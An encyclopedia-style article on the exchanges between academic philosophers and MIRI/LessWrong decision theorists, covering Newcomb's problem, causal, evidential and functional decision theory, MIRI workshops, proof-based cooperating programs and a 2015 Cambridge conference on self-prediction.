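# Meetings and online exchanges between academic philosophers and AI decision theorists

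## Two research communities and the decision problems they dispute

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The basic rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add the results to get the option's expected utility, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Theorists disagree about which probability to use. For most choices the disagreement makes no difference, because every proposed probability is the same number. The probabilities differ when somebody has predicted the choice in advance, or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice.

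Philosophers have argued over these decision problems since 1969. In the 2000s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and people who write on the web forum LessWrong took them up for reasons to do with artificial intelligence. This second group proposed its own theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Since 2013, members of the two groups have met at workshops and conferences, written papers together and criticised one another online. They mainly dispute whether FDT is the right account of rational choice, and some critics doubt that it is a finished theory.

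### The two groups

The academic literature is much older and larger than that of the AI decision theorists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces it to Robert Nozick, who in 1969 published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, and to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 separated the two theories that still divide the field. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should judge an act by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should judge an act by how good an outcome one should expect, given that one does it. Philosophers have not settled how to formalize these theories. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, a June 2026 paper, offers new formal definitions of both and adds a third theory, but says universal acceptance is unlikely, given the "deep-rooted disagreements within the field".

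By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. From 2013 to 2018 its researchers worked on mathematical problems behind AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human interests, and ran workshops for people from other fields. MIRI has since turned mostly to public outreach and governance, so most of its work on decision theory is from the earlier period. Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in February 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. It grew out of his blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, and most of the new theories described below were first discussed there.

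AI researchers have practical reasons to care about Newcomb's problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that anyone who cannot state what the best decision is in theory is probably not ready to program a machine to approximate it. Other people can also predict a program in ways they cannot predict a person, by copying it, running it in a simulation, or reading its source code. The paper's example is an artificial agent dealing with its own programmers, who can predict its behaviour with 90% accuracy, which is enough for the problem to arise.

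The AI decision theorists object that causal decision theory (CDT), which they call the modern academic standard, gives advice that depends on when the agent consults it. Suppose a CDT agent is about to be copied and will then play a game against the copy in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite its own code to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change. Afterward it sees no reason to, because changing its own code can no longer affect the copy. Many philosophers would agree that CDT behaves this way but deny that this is a flaw. They distinguish a criterion of rightness (a standard for which acts are right) from a decision procedure (a method for choosing), and part of the later dispute was about which of these functional decision theory (FDT) was supposed to be.

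### Newcomb's problem

An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast the choice and left. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it forecast one-boxing, and nothing if it forecast two-boxing.

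| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent judges each choice by what it would be evidence of. Given that she takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes two, the million is there with probability 0.01, so two boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box, and with these sums she would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

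A CDT agent reasons that the predictor has gone, so nothing he does now can put money into box B or take it out. If p is his probability that box B is full, taking only that box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. He takes both because doing so is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

An FDT agent thinks of her choice as the output of a function, a fixed way of getting from beliefs and goals to an act. To forecast her choice the predictor had to model that function, and got the model right 99% of the time. So if the function returns "one box", her hand takes one box and the million is very probably there; if it returns "two boxes", her hand takes both and box B is very probably empty. That gives $990,000 against $11,000, and she takes one box. The figures match EDT's, though the reasons behind them differ. (In working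 the EDT case, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, print $999,000 for one box. It is a slip, and their FDT calculation has the right figure.)

Causal theorists have long faced the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?", since one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. They usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. They can also grant that it is wise, before the predictor makes the forecast, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking only one box is a mistake once the money is in place. The philosopher James Joyce gave this argument to a character called Rachel, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at length in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). Rachel admits that she would rather be the one-boxing type. She envies the one-boxer's options, but she doesn't see that as a reason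 to make the one-boxer's choice.

Yudkowsky rejected this. He wrote that "Rational agents should WIN" and argued that the predictor pays for a choice however a person reaches it. In their joint paper, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Newcomb's predictor with one who pays only people who always pick the alphabetically first option. They say the second predictor would be unfair because it rewards a particular way of thinking, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably leaves box A behind.

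It is hard to find a neutral way to compare one-boxing with two-boxing. Comparing the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers lets the contents of box B vary with the choice, which causal theorists say a deliberating agent must not do. But if the contents are held fixed, the comparison assumes CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares recognize this second problem. They observe that every theory has its own notion of one act's dominating another, so an appeal to dominance cannot settle the dispute. They then propose average winnings as the test, which a causal theorist need not accept.

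### One formula with three probabilities

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write out the three theories so that the difference is confined to a single term. In slightly simplified notation:

```
EDT    U(a) = Σ  P(s | a)                  × u(a, s)
CDT    U(a) = Σ  P(s | do(act = a))        × u(a, s)
FDT    U(a) = Σ  P(s | do(algorithm = a))  × u(a, s)
```

Here a is an act, s is a possible state of the world (box B full or box B empty), and u(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s. The agent should choose the act with the highest U.

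EDT uses ordinary conditional probability, the probability of a full box among the cases where the agent does a. The "do" in the CDT formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects, sets the act to a by hand, and lets the change spread only downstream, along the arrows that lead out of the act. The forecast is not downstream of the act, so the probability of a full box is p on either choice, and CDT gives two-boxing a constant $1,000 advantage.

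The FDT graph has an extra node for the output of the agent's decision algorithm, with arrows to both the act and the forecast. Setting that node to "one box" changes both, so the probability of a full box becomes 0.99. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes this with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

The extra arrows represent subjunctive dependence, which holds between two events when both would differ if the same function gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who reads 7336 on one can be confident that the other displays the same number, though neither sends the other a signal. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because a different colour for one would not have changed the other. They treat causal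 dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, what a clerk copies down from a calculator depends on the sum both causally and subjunctively.

The relation also distinguishes FDT from the simple advice to take one box. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes, and the predictor goes by eye colour alone. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that an FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction no longer depends on how she decides. In the more usual situation, where the act is correlated only with its effects, the three probabilities are equal and the three verdicts are the same.

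The drawback of the extra node is that the agent must ask what would be true if a function with one definite output had a different one. This is a logical counterfactual. Both FDT papers concede that nobody has a full theory of such claims, and critics have raised this as an objection ever since.

### Four related cases

The twin prisoner's dilemma puts two people who reason exactly alike in separate rooms, where each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction, and David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems share a structure. A CDT agent defects because she cannot affect her twin's choice and gains $1,000 by defecting whatever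 the twin does. An EDT agent cooperates because her own cooperation is strong evidence that her twin will cooperate. An FDT agent also cooperates, because she treats both choices as outputs of the same function.

The smoking lesion problem supports the opposite conclusion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because their decision doesn't affect whether they have the lesion.

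EDT's defenders reply with the tickle defence. An agent who notices her own craving already has the evidence that she is at risk of cancer, and lighting the cigarette adds nothing to it. By the same reasoning, though, she should probably take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also object to the smoking example and advise philosophers to drop it, because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so there would be no correlation.

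The smoking lesion problem is still discussed because much depends on whether it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper held that cases of this sort do, in which case nobody can consistently smoke and take one box. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) replied with a test that a causal theorist can apply. If a CDT agent can bind himself to take one box before the predictor looks at him, he will do so, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. In the lesion case, he will refuse to bind himself to abstain, because doing so would not improve his health. (Yudkowsky used chewing gum and throat abscesses so that real knowledge about tobacco would not interfere.) The test shows a difference between the cases, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of whether that difference still matters after the predictor has left.

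The dispute was still going on in August 2026. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) presents a series of four problems. In the first, a lesion affects the desire to smoke, and in the second, a lesion affects the decision rule a person uses. The third is a Newcomb problem with the same forecast for every participant, and the fourth is the standard version. Anyone who agrees with CDT on the first problem but not the last should be able to identify the step where they stop agreeing. A defender of FDT could answer that it is the first step where the forecast depends on the agent's own decision function, but would then have to say exactly when that happens.

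FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT in the two remaining cases. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and he considers death as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once safe in the city, CDT and EDT agents see only a loss in paying. They know this beforehand, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay on arrival, so it can promise honestly and gets the ride.

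In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are made of glass, and the predictor fills box B only if it forecasts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose she does see them full. CDT and EDT then compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and recommend taking both boxes. An FDT agent takes only box B. She works out which output for the input "both boxes full" has the best results overall, rather than treating the sight of the money as settling which world she is in. If that output were "two boxes", she would very probably never have seen box B full. Assuming that she would take both boxes on finding box B empty, the expected values are $990,010 for the output "one box" and $11,000 for "two boxes".

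Yudkowsky and Soares admit that most people favour taking both boxes in this case. They reply that it has the same structure as the hitchhiker case, with the million in place of the ride, and that intuitions that favour paying the driver but not leaving the $1,000 are too inconsistent to trust. But one could equally conclude that paying the driver is decent rather than rational.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
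| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Transparent boxes, both full | two boxes | two boxes | one box |

### From timeless to functional decision theory

On the MIRI side, Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory (TDT) before updateless decision theory (UDT) appeared, but published it later. In his 2008 post he wrote that he had already worked out a theory that takes one box, but had shelved it because the write-up was turning into a small book. The LessWrong contributor Wei Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so in August 2009 he posted his own synthesis of ideas from the forum, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The theory in it became known as UDT. Yudkowsky's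 paper on TDT followed in 2010.

TDT adds a node to a causal graph for the output of an abstract computation and treats the agent's decision as that output. The FDT formula above developed from this idea. Dai started from a program instead, asking the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, with access to its own source code and an input, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data. The world is a larger program that calls S at various points, so choosing an output determines what every such call returns, including calls inside a predictor.

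Dai's agent also never updates its probabilities on what it sees. Counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, shows the effect. A fair coin comes up heads, and a predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up tails, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on heads. An agent that updates on heads keeps its money. Dai's agent, which starts with $100, compares paying and refusing as they stood before the toss. With a reliable predictor, paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so it pays. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, motivates this approach by arguing that CDT and EDT agents would agree to the deal if asked beforehand but refuse when the moment comes, and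 that an AI with this inconsistency has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky.

Dai's first version chose an output for the input at hand. In February 2010 he changed it to choose a whole policy, a mapping f from every possible input to an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the later form as

```
EU(f) = Σ  M(f, E) × U(E)
```

where E runs over possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its value. The agent finds the best f once, before any input, and then looks up what f returns for the input it gets.

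MIRI introduced FDT publicly on 18 March 2017 in *New paper*, which announced a paper by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and the academic decision theorist Ben Levinstein. Yudkowsky and Soares's longer paper came out that October. FDT keeps TDT's graph surgery, but its authors say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses policies, as UDT does. They also list forerunners from academic philosophy, including David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn. According to Soares and Fallenstein, Spohn came up with the idea of intervening on the decision rather than the act independently of Yudkowsky. So a philosopher who defends something like FDT may not have got it from MIRI.

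### The record of the exchanges

The record of the meetings and arguments since 2013 consists of attendance lists, conference programmes, journal papers, forum threads, surveys and citations. Attendance is the weakest evidence of influence. A list shows that two people were at the same event, but not what either believed before or afterwards, and organisers tend to invite people who are already interested. A joint paper is better evidence. Levinstein publicly backed functional decision theory by co-writing *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020, though the paper doesn't show when or why he came to agree with it. Wolfgang Schwarz's published referee report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, records his reasons for resisting the theory. Contact can also leave a view unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares report that in a 2015 conversation Joyce accepted the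 shifting advice they object to in causal decision theory and held that it was rational.

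## MIRI research workshops that philosophers attended

MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 meetings between November 2012 and July 2018, nearly all in Berkeley, and names the participants at all but four. Academic philosophers came to five of the meetings.

| Workshop | Philosophers | All participants | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2013, Berkeley | Kenny Easwaran (USC) | 11 | Decision theory |
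| November 2013, Oxford | Gregory Wheeler and Catrin Campbell-Moore (both LMU Munich) | 11 | Reflective agents, probability and logic |
| December 2013, Berkeley | Gregory Wheeler | 13 | Logic and probability |
| June 2015, Berkeley | Preston Greene (NTU) | 11 | Decision theory |
| August 2015, Berkeley | Ben Levinstein (Oxford) | 11 | Decision theory |

Philosophers filled six of these 57 places, including two filled by Wheeler. The number may be slightly higher, since MIRI's lists give each person's institution but not the department. MIRI was mainly looking for mathematicians, and when it announced the September 2013 workshop, it invited applications from people with "a strong mathematics background". The lists do not record what anyone argued or conceded.

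The two workshops Wheeler attended were not about decision theory, so only Easwaran, Greene and Levinstein came to workshops on the subject that divides the two communities. One topic in Oxford was logical omniscience, the requirement in ordinary probability theory that a reasoner be certain of every logical truth, which no real reasoner can be. In December the group also worked on the "Löbian obstacle", a limit on how far an agent that acts on proofs can trust a successor that reasons the same way. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) lists seven short write-ups, produced quickly because results from earlier workshops had taken so long to appear.

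### September 2013

Easwaran's fellow participants included Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), and Gary Drescher, whose 2006 book *Good and Real* introduced the term "subjunctive dependence". According to MIRI's summary, the group brainstormed "well-posed problems", extended earlier work on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, made some progress on formalizing UDT, and invented new test cases.

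*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written by a participant, describes the work on UDT. The work began with a version of counterfactual mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. An agent too weak to compute the digit should agree to pay, as it would before a coin toss, while an agent that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But if the weak agent could write the strong one, it would write one that pays. The participant concluded that an agent should sometimes ignore what it can calculate and use a "logical prior", a set of probabilities inherited from makers who could not do the calculation.

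Two attempts to construct such a prior failed. The third used the lengths of proofs. If an agent will not do a, then "if it does a, it gets $10" is provable, as it would be with any other sum, because a false premise implies anything. These spurious proofs tend to be long because they must first simulate the agent to show that it won't do a. The proposal was to draw proofs at random, favoring short ones, discard the invalid ones, and keep those that derive some payoff from "the agent does a". The share that derives a given payoff is the probability of that payoff if the agent does a. The method also works in a theory that contains a false claim about a digit of pi. A further change, borrowed from Dai, makes the agent choose which program to run next, so that it still calculates the digit when someone offers an ordinary bet on it.

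This was an early attempt at the logical counterfactuals that functional decision theory (FDT) needs. The participant named the algorithm "UDT1.5" in case it turned out to be wrong, and said that most of the ideas were their own and Paul Christiano's, building on Dai's work. Easwaran does not appear in the account.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

The work on cooperation came from a three-week workshop in April 2013. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) is about two programs that play the game once, after each has read the other's source code. Earlier writers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a program that differs from it by even one irrelevant character. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other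 never finish.

Their alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect each to wait for the other and both to defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system that includes the usual axioms of arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. The argument for two FairBots, called 1 and 2, goes as follows.

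1. If there is a proof that 1 cooperates, 2 will find it and cooperate. If there is a proof that 2 cooperates, 1 will find it and cooperate.
2. A proof that both cooperate would supply a proof about each. So if "both cooperate" has a proof, both do cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the programs' code, so the formal system can prove them.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "both cooperate". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

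The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so nobody can exploit it as long as arithmetic proves only true statements. A practical version would search proofs up to some fixed length, and the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gives up the higher payoff it would get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues compare this to a person with a cold who infects friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and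 defects against CooperateBot. The second proof requires a stronger system, which assumes that the ordinary axioms are consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot means showing that no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists, and if the axioms were inconsistent, they would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues say that alternatives to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) inspired their work, and they compare the game to Newcomb's problem. But a causal theorist can accept the theorem. Someone choosing a program to enter in such a game has an ordinary causal reason to enter FairBot, because the opponent will read the code. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents would therefore cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, since real agents cannot exchange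 source code with perfect reliability and the computations might be impossibly long. They also show that no program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can punish any feature of a program's code.

Easwaran is one of fifteen people the paper thanks for comments. The paper's later influence is easier to find in computer science. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) records that a version of the paper appeared at a workshop of the AI conference AAAI-14. Andrew Critch, who had been at the April workshop, extended the result to programs with limited computing resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (December 2025) still uses the FairBot proof.

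### The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem

Yudkowsky posted the best-known of the test cases on LessWrong as *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013). Some readers thought it was a joke until someone at the workshop wrote that it was not a parody.

Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B displays a number, 1033. Omega, a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time, chose the number. It picks a prime number if it predicts that the player will take only box B, and a composite (non-prime) number if it predicts that the player will take both. A bank pays the player $1,000,000 if the number is prime. Separately, a lottery draws a number at random and pays the player $2,000,000 if that number is composite. Today the lottery has also drawn 1033. The player has played thousands of times before, so the coincidence isn't suspicious. The player has two minutes to decide, and a trolley will run over anyone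 who tries to factor the number.

A CDT agent takes both boxes, since the number is already fixed and box A adds $1,000. An EDT agent also takes both, because doing so is strong evidence that 1033 is composite, in which case the lottery pays. Her expected winnings are 0.999 × $2,001,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000 = $2,000,000 if she takes both boxes, and 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000 if she takes only box B.

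An FDT agent takes only box B. Omega's number depends on her decision function, but the lottery's number does not. When she imagines deciding otherwise, she should imagine Omega's number changing while the lottery's stays the same, so the two would no longer match. Her choice makes no difference to how often she wins the lottery.

*Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2021) compares the three agents over many rounds. Soares assumes that Omega matches the lottery's number whenever it can while still predicting correctly. Let p be the proportion of lottery numbers that are composite, and ignore Omega's rare mistakes.

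| Agent | Average winnings | If p is one half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | $1,000 + p × $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| EDT | $1,000,000 + p × $1,001,000 | $1,500,500 |
| FDT | $1,000,000 + p × $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The EDT agent takes both boxes only when the numbers match. If the lottery number is composite, Omega can match it, and the EDT agent collects $2,001,000. With the same lottery number, an FDT agent would have seen a different, prime number in box B and collected $3,000,000. If the lottery number is prime, Omega has to show the EDT agent a different prime, and she takes box B for $1,000,000.

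But these averages cover all rounds, and the question is about a round in which the numbers match. In such rounds, FDT agents nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both boxes nearly always leave with about twice that. One reader asked why taking both was supposed to be the bad decision. The reply was that the player controls Omega's number but not the lottery. This is the same reasoning FDT applies to the transparent boxes, and a causal theorist will reject it for the same reasons.

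Readers also complained that the problem doesn't specify what Omega would do against players for whom it could be right in more than one way. If Omega avoided matching a composite lottery number, for example, the EDT agent would never see a match and would earn as much as the FDT agent. A defender replied that the missing details can produce ties but do not reverse the ranking. Soares calls the problem a rare case in which CDT and EDT agree with each other and disagree with FDT. A commenter pointed out that the transparent-box problem already has this feature if the predictor makes occasional mistakes. The new version did fool more people, including quite a few LessWrong readers who wanted to take both boxes.

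### The 2015 workshops and the end of the philosophers' visits

MIRI next invited philosophers in the summer of 2015, when it held six introductory workshops for researchers from different fields. Three were on "logical decision theory", a label for theories in the same family as UDT and FDT. Greene came to the second and Levinstein to the third. Each lasted three days. MIRI links to posts about projects that participants began there, but doesn't say which participants worked on them. The June post is *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case*, and the August post, *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, returned to a subject from September 2013. Levinstein later wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares, who was also there in August, but the workshop page doesn't connect the paper to the workshop.

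MIRI names no academic philosopher among the attendees of any later workshop. It continued to work on decision theory with people it already knew. In May 2014, nine veterans of earlier meetings attended a workshop on decision theory and "tiling agents", which are agents that build trustworthy successors (MIRI, 2014). In August 2016, another nine veterans met to work on decision theory and logical counterfactuals. MIRI also held four workshops on machine learning and AI safety in 2016 and 2017, mostly for people with a background in machine learning.

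In May and June 2016 MIRI ran four workshops in a colloquium series, each with 14 to 20 participants, but published only the participants' institutions, not their names. MIRI lists Oxford, Princeton and Columbia for the workshop on multi-agent dilemmas, so a philosopher could have attended.

### An Oxford thesis from the 2017 summer program

MIRI's contact with philosophy students continued outside the workshop series. In 2017 MIRI ran an AI Summer Fellows Program with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Samuel Barnett thanks MIRI's Abram Demski and the program's other participants for early discussions of the thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves supervised. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, dates the thesis to 2018 and lists Barnett as an Oxford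 undergraduate.

In his thesis, Barnett takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a psychological twin, as MIRI's researchers would. But he rejects both the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for one-boxing and FDT. He argues that it is contradictory to suppose that a decision function has an output other than its actual one, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. An FDT agent could therefore "prove" that the option it is going to reject would pay any sum. (The 2013 workshop's preference for short proofs was meant to exclude this kind of reasoning.) Yudkowsky and Soares had called the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Barnett is willing to grant that, since nobody has a full analysis of causation either, but he thinks a purely causal theory can avoid the problem.

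His alternative is policy-based causal decision theory. In the notation used earlier, with o for an outcome, its formula is

```
U(a) = Σ  P(o | do(policy = "do a in this problem"))  × u(o)
```

The policy is the earliest physical object that implements the agent's way of deciding. For a program, this is the original source code. Newcomb's predictor bases its forecast on the policy, so changing the policy changes what is in box B by ordinary causation. In the smoking lesion problem, the policy has no effect on the lesion, so the agent smokes.

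Barnett's theory and FDT give different results for some twins. If two students each build an agent by copying the same algorithm from a professor's whiteboard, then on Barnett's theory the writing on the board is the policy of both agents, and each should cooperate. If the professor instead writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to produce identical algorithms, then on Barnett's theory neither agent's policy affects the other, so each should defect. Under FDT, each should cooperate in both cases, since the function is the same.

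Barnett admits that he finds no compelling argument for paying in counterfactual mugging, though his theory recommends it. He also worries that the line between a policy and the things that merely influence it is arbitrary. A causal theorist would ask how a choice made today can determine source code that somebody wrote years ago. Barnett answers that choosing an act in a given problem already amounts to choosing what kind of agent to be and to have been in the past.

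## The 2015 Cambridge conference on agents that predict their own choices

In May 2015, thirteen philosophers and five people with ties to MIRI spoke at a conference in Cambridge, England, on self-prediction, which means having beliefs or proofs about what one will choose while still choosing. No MIRI workshop had listed more than two academic philosophers. The topic interested philosophers because they disagreed about whether a person can assign a probability to her own choice while making it. MIRI's researchers were interested because they had found that when a program can prove things about itself, those proofs can lead it to make an absurd choice.

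### The programme and the funding

The conference ran from 13 to 19 May at Newnham College. Cambridge philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price organised it with MIRI and the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

The two announcements differ on who paid for the workshop. In CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)*, the organisers thank the Analysis Trust and the Mind Association, two bodies that support academic philosophy, and, last, MIRI. Ahmed wrote in *Self Prediction in Decision Theory and AI*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, that MIRI funded the workshop and the other two gave additional money for graduate bursaries. His account is more specific, so MIRI probably paid for most of it, though neither announcement gives an amount.

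Ahmed's message to the logicians listed five speakers, all philosophers. *SELF-PREDICTION IN DECISION THEORY AND AI*, the version for an AI mailing list, kept two of them and added the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Stuart Russell. Neither message listed a speaker from MIRI. The full list of speakers comes from MIRI, which updated it during the conference.

| Field | Speakers |
| --- | --- |
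| Philosophy (13) | Arif Ahmed, Catrin Campbell-Moore, Kenny Easwaran, Preston Greene, Julia Haas, Alan Hájek, Jenann Ismael, James Joyce, Huw Price, Wlodek Rabinowicz, Katie Steele, H. Orri Stefánsson, Reuben Stern |
| Academic computer science (2) | Joseph Halpern (Cornell), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| MIRI staff (3) | Benja Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, Nate Soares |
| Others with ties to MIRI (2) | Stuart Armstrong (Oxford, a MIRI research associate), Vladimir Slepnev (Google, a former workshop participant) |

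Of the thirteen philosophers, only Easwaran, Campbell-Moore and Greene also appear in MIRI's workshop lists.

### Can a person predict the choice she is making?

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that an agent cannot rationally assign a probability to a choice while she is still making it. For example, a diner deciding between red wine and white cannot rationally be 70% sure that she will order red. Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" became the usual name for this view. It applies only to the choice she is currently making, so the waiter may put odds on her order, and she may put odds on what she will drink next Tuesday.

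The question bears on Newcomb's problem because the agent's probability for her own act determines other probabilities. Someone who faces a 99% accurate predictor, and is 70% sure that she will take one box, should be 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 69.6% sure that box B is full. If she may not assign a probability to her own act, she may not assign one to box B being full either. A CDT agent doesn't need that probability here, since she takes both boxes whatever it is, but she does need a probability for the prediction in problems where the better act depends on what was predicted.

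Wolfgang Spohn, one of the academic forerunners of FDT, argued in 1977 that an agent doesn't need to assign probabilities to her own acts. In his account, she asks what each act would lead to and how much she would like the result, and then does what she likes best. Hájek replies in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that this is true of only some decision theories. The EDT formula uses the probability of a state given an act, which most textbooks define as the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. (Hájek has long campaigned against that definition, so he can't rely heavily on this reply.) He adds that CDT also needs probabilities for acts when an agent takes her own act to be correlated with the facts about what her acts would cause.

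Spohn and Levi also appealed to betting. People who define a probability as a betting rate hold that someone is 70% sure of rain when 70 cents is her fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Suppose the diner is offered a ticket that pays $1 if she orders red. If she buys it for 70 cents and orders red, she is certain to gain 30 cents, so the ticket just makes red wine 30 cents more attractive. Whether she buys it depends on what she wants to drink, and doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to order red.

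Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the difficulty to Frank Ramsey's 1926 account of degrees of belief. Ramsey measured a person's degrees of belief by her choices among bets. Liu and Price show that in his system, a bet on whether she accepts another bet only adds a fixed prize for accepting it, so the system cannot assign a probability to the choice itself. Hájek accepts the point about bets and concludes that probabilities are not betting rates. His example is a man who falls asleep every night and is confident that he will tonight, until somebody offers him a million dollars if he does. The bet will probably keep him awake, but he had a legitimate probability for falling asleep before it was offered.

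Another of Levi's arguments concerned a rational agent who is certain that she will choose rationally. If she assigns probabilities to her options, she must give zero to every irrational one. Levi counted an option as available only if the agent regards it as a real possibility, so her available options would be exactly the rational ones. The principles of rational choice would then have nothing left to exclude. Levi concluded that an agent must not assign probabilities to her options while deliberating.

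Hájek attacks several steps. A rational agent need not be certain of her own rationality, and her evidence will usually leave some doubt. Even if she is certain that she will choose well, she may need time to work out which choice that is, and until then the bad options remain possible for her. Being sure that one won't do something also differs from being unable to do it. Levi might have replied that he meant an ideal reasoner, who sees the right option at once, but Hájek answers that such a reasoner doesn't deliberate at all.

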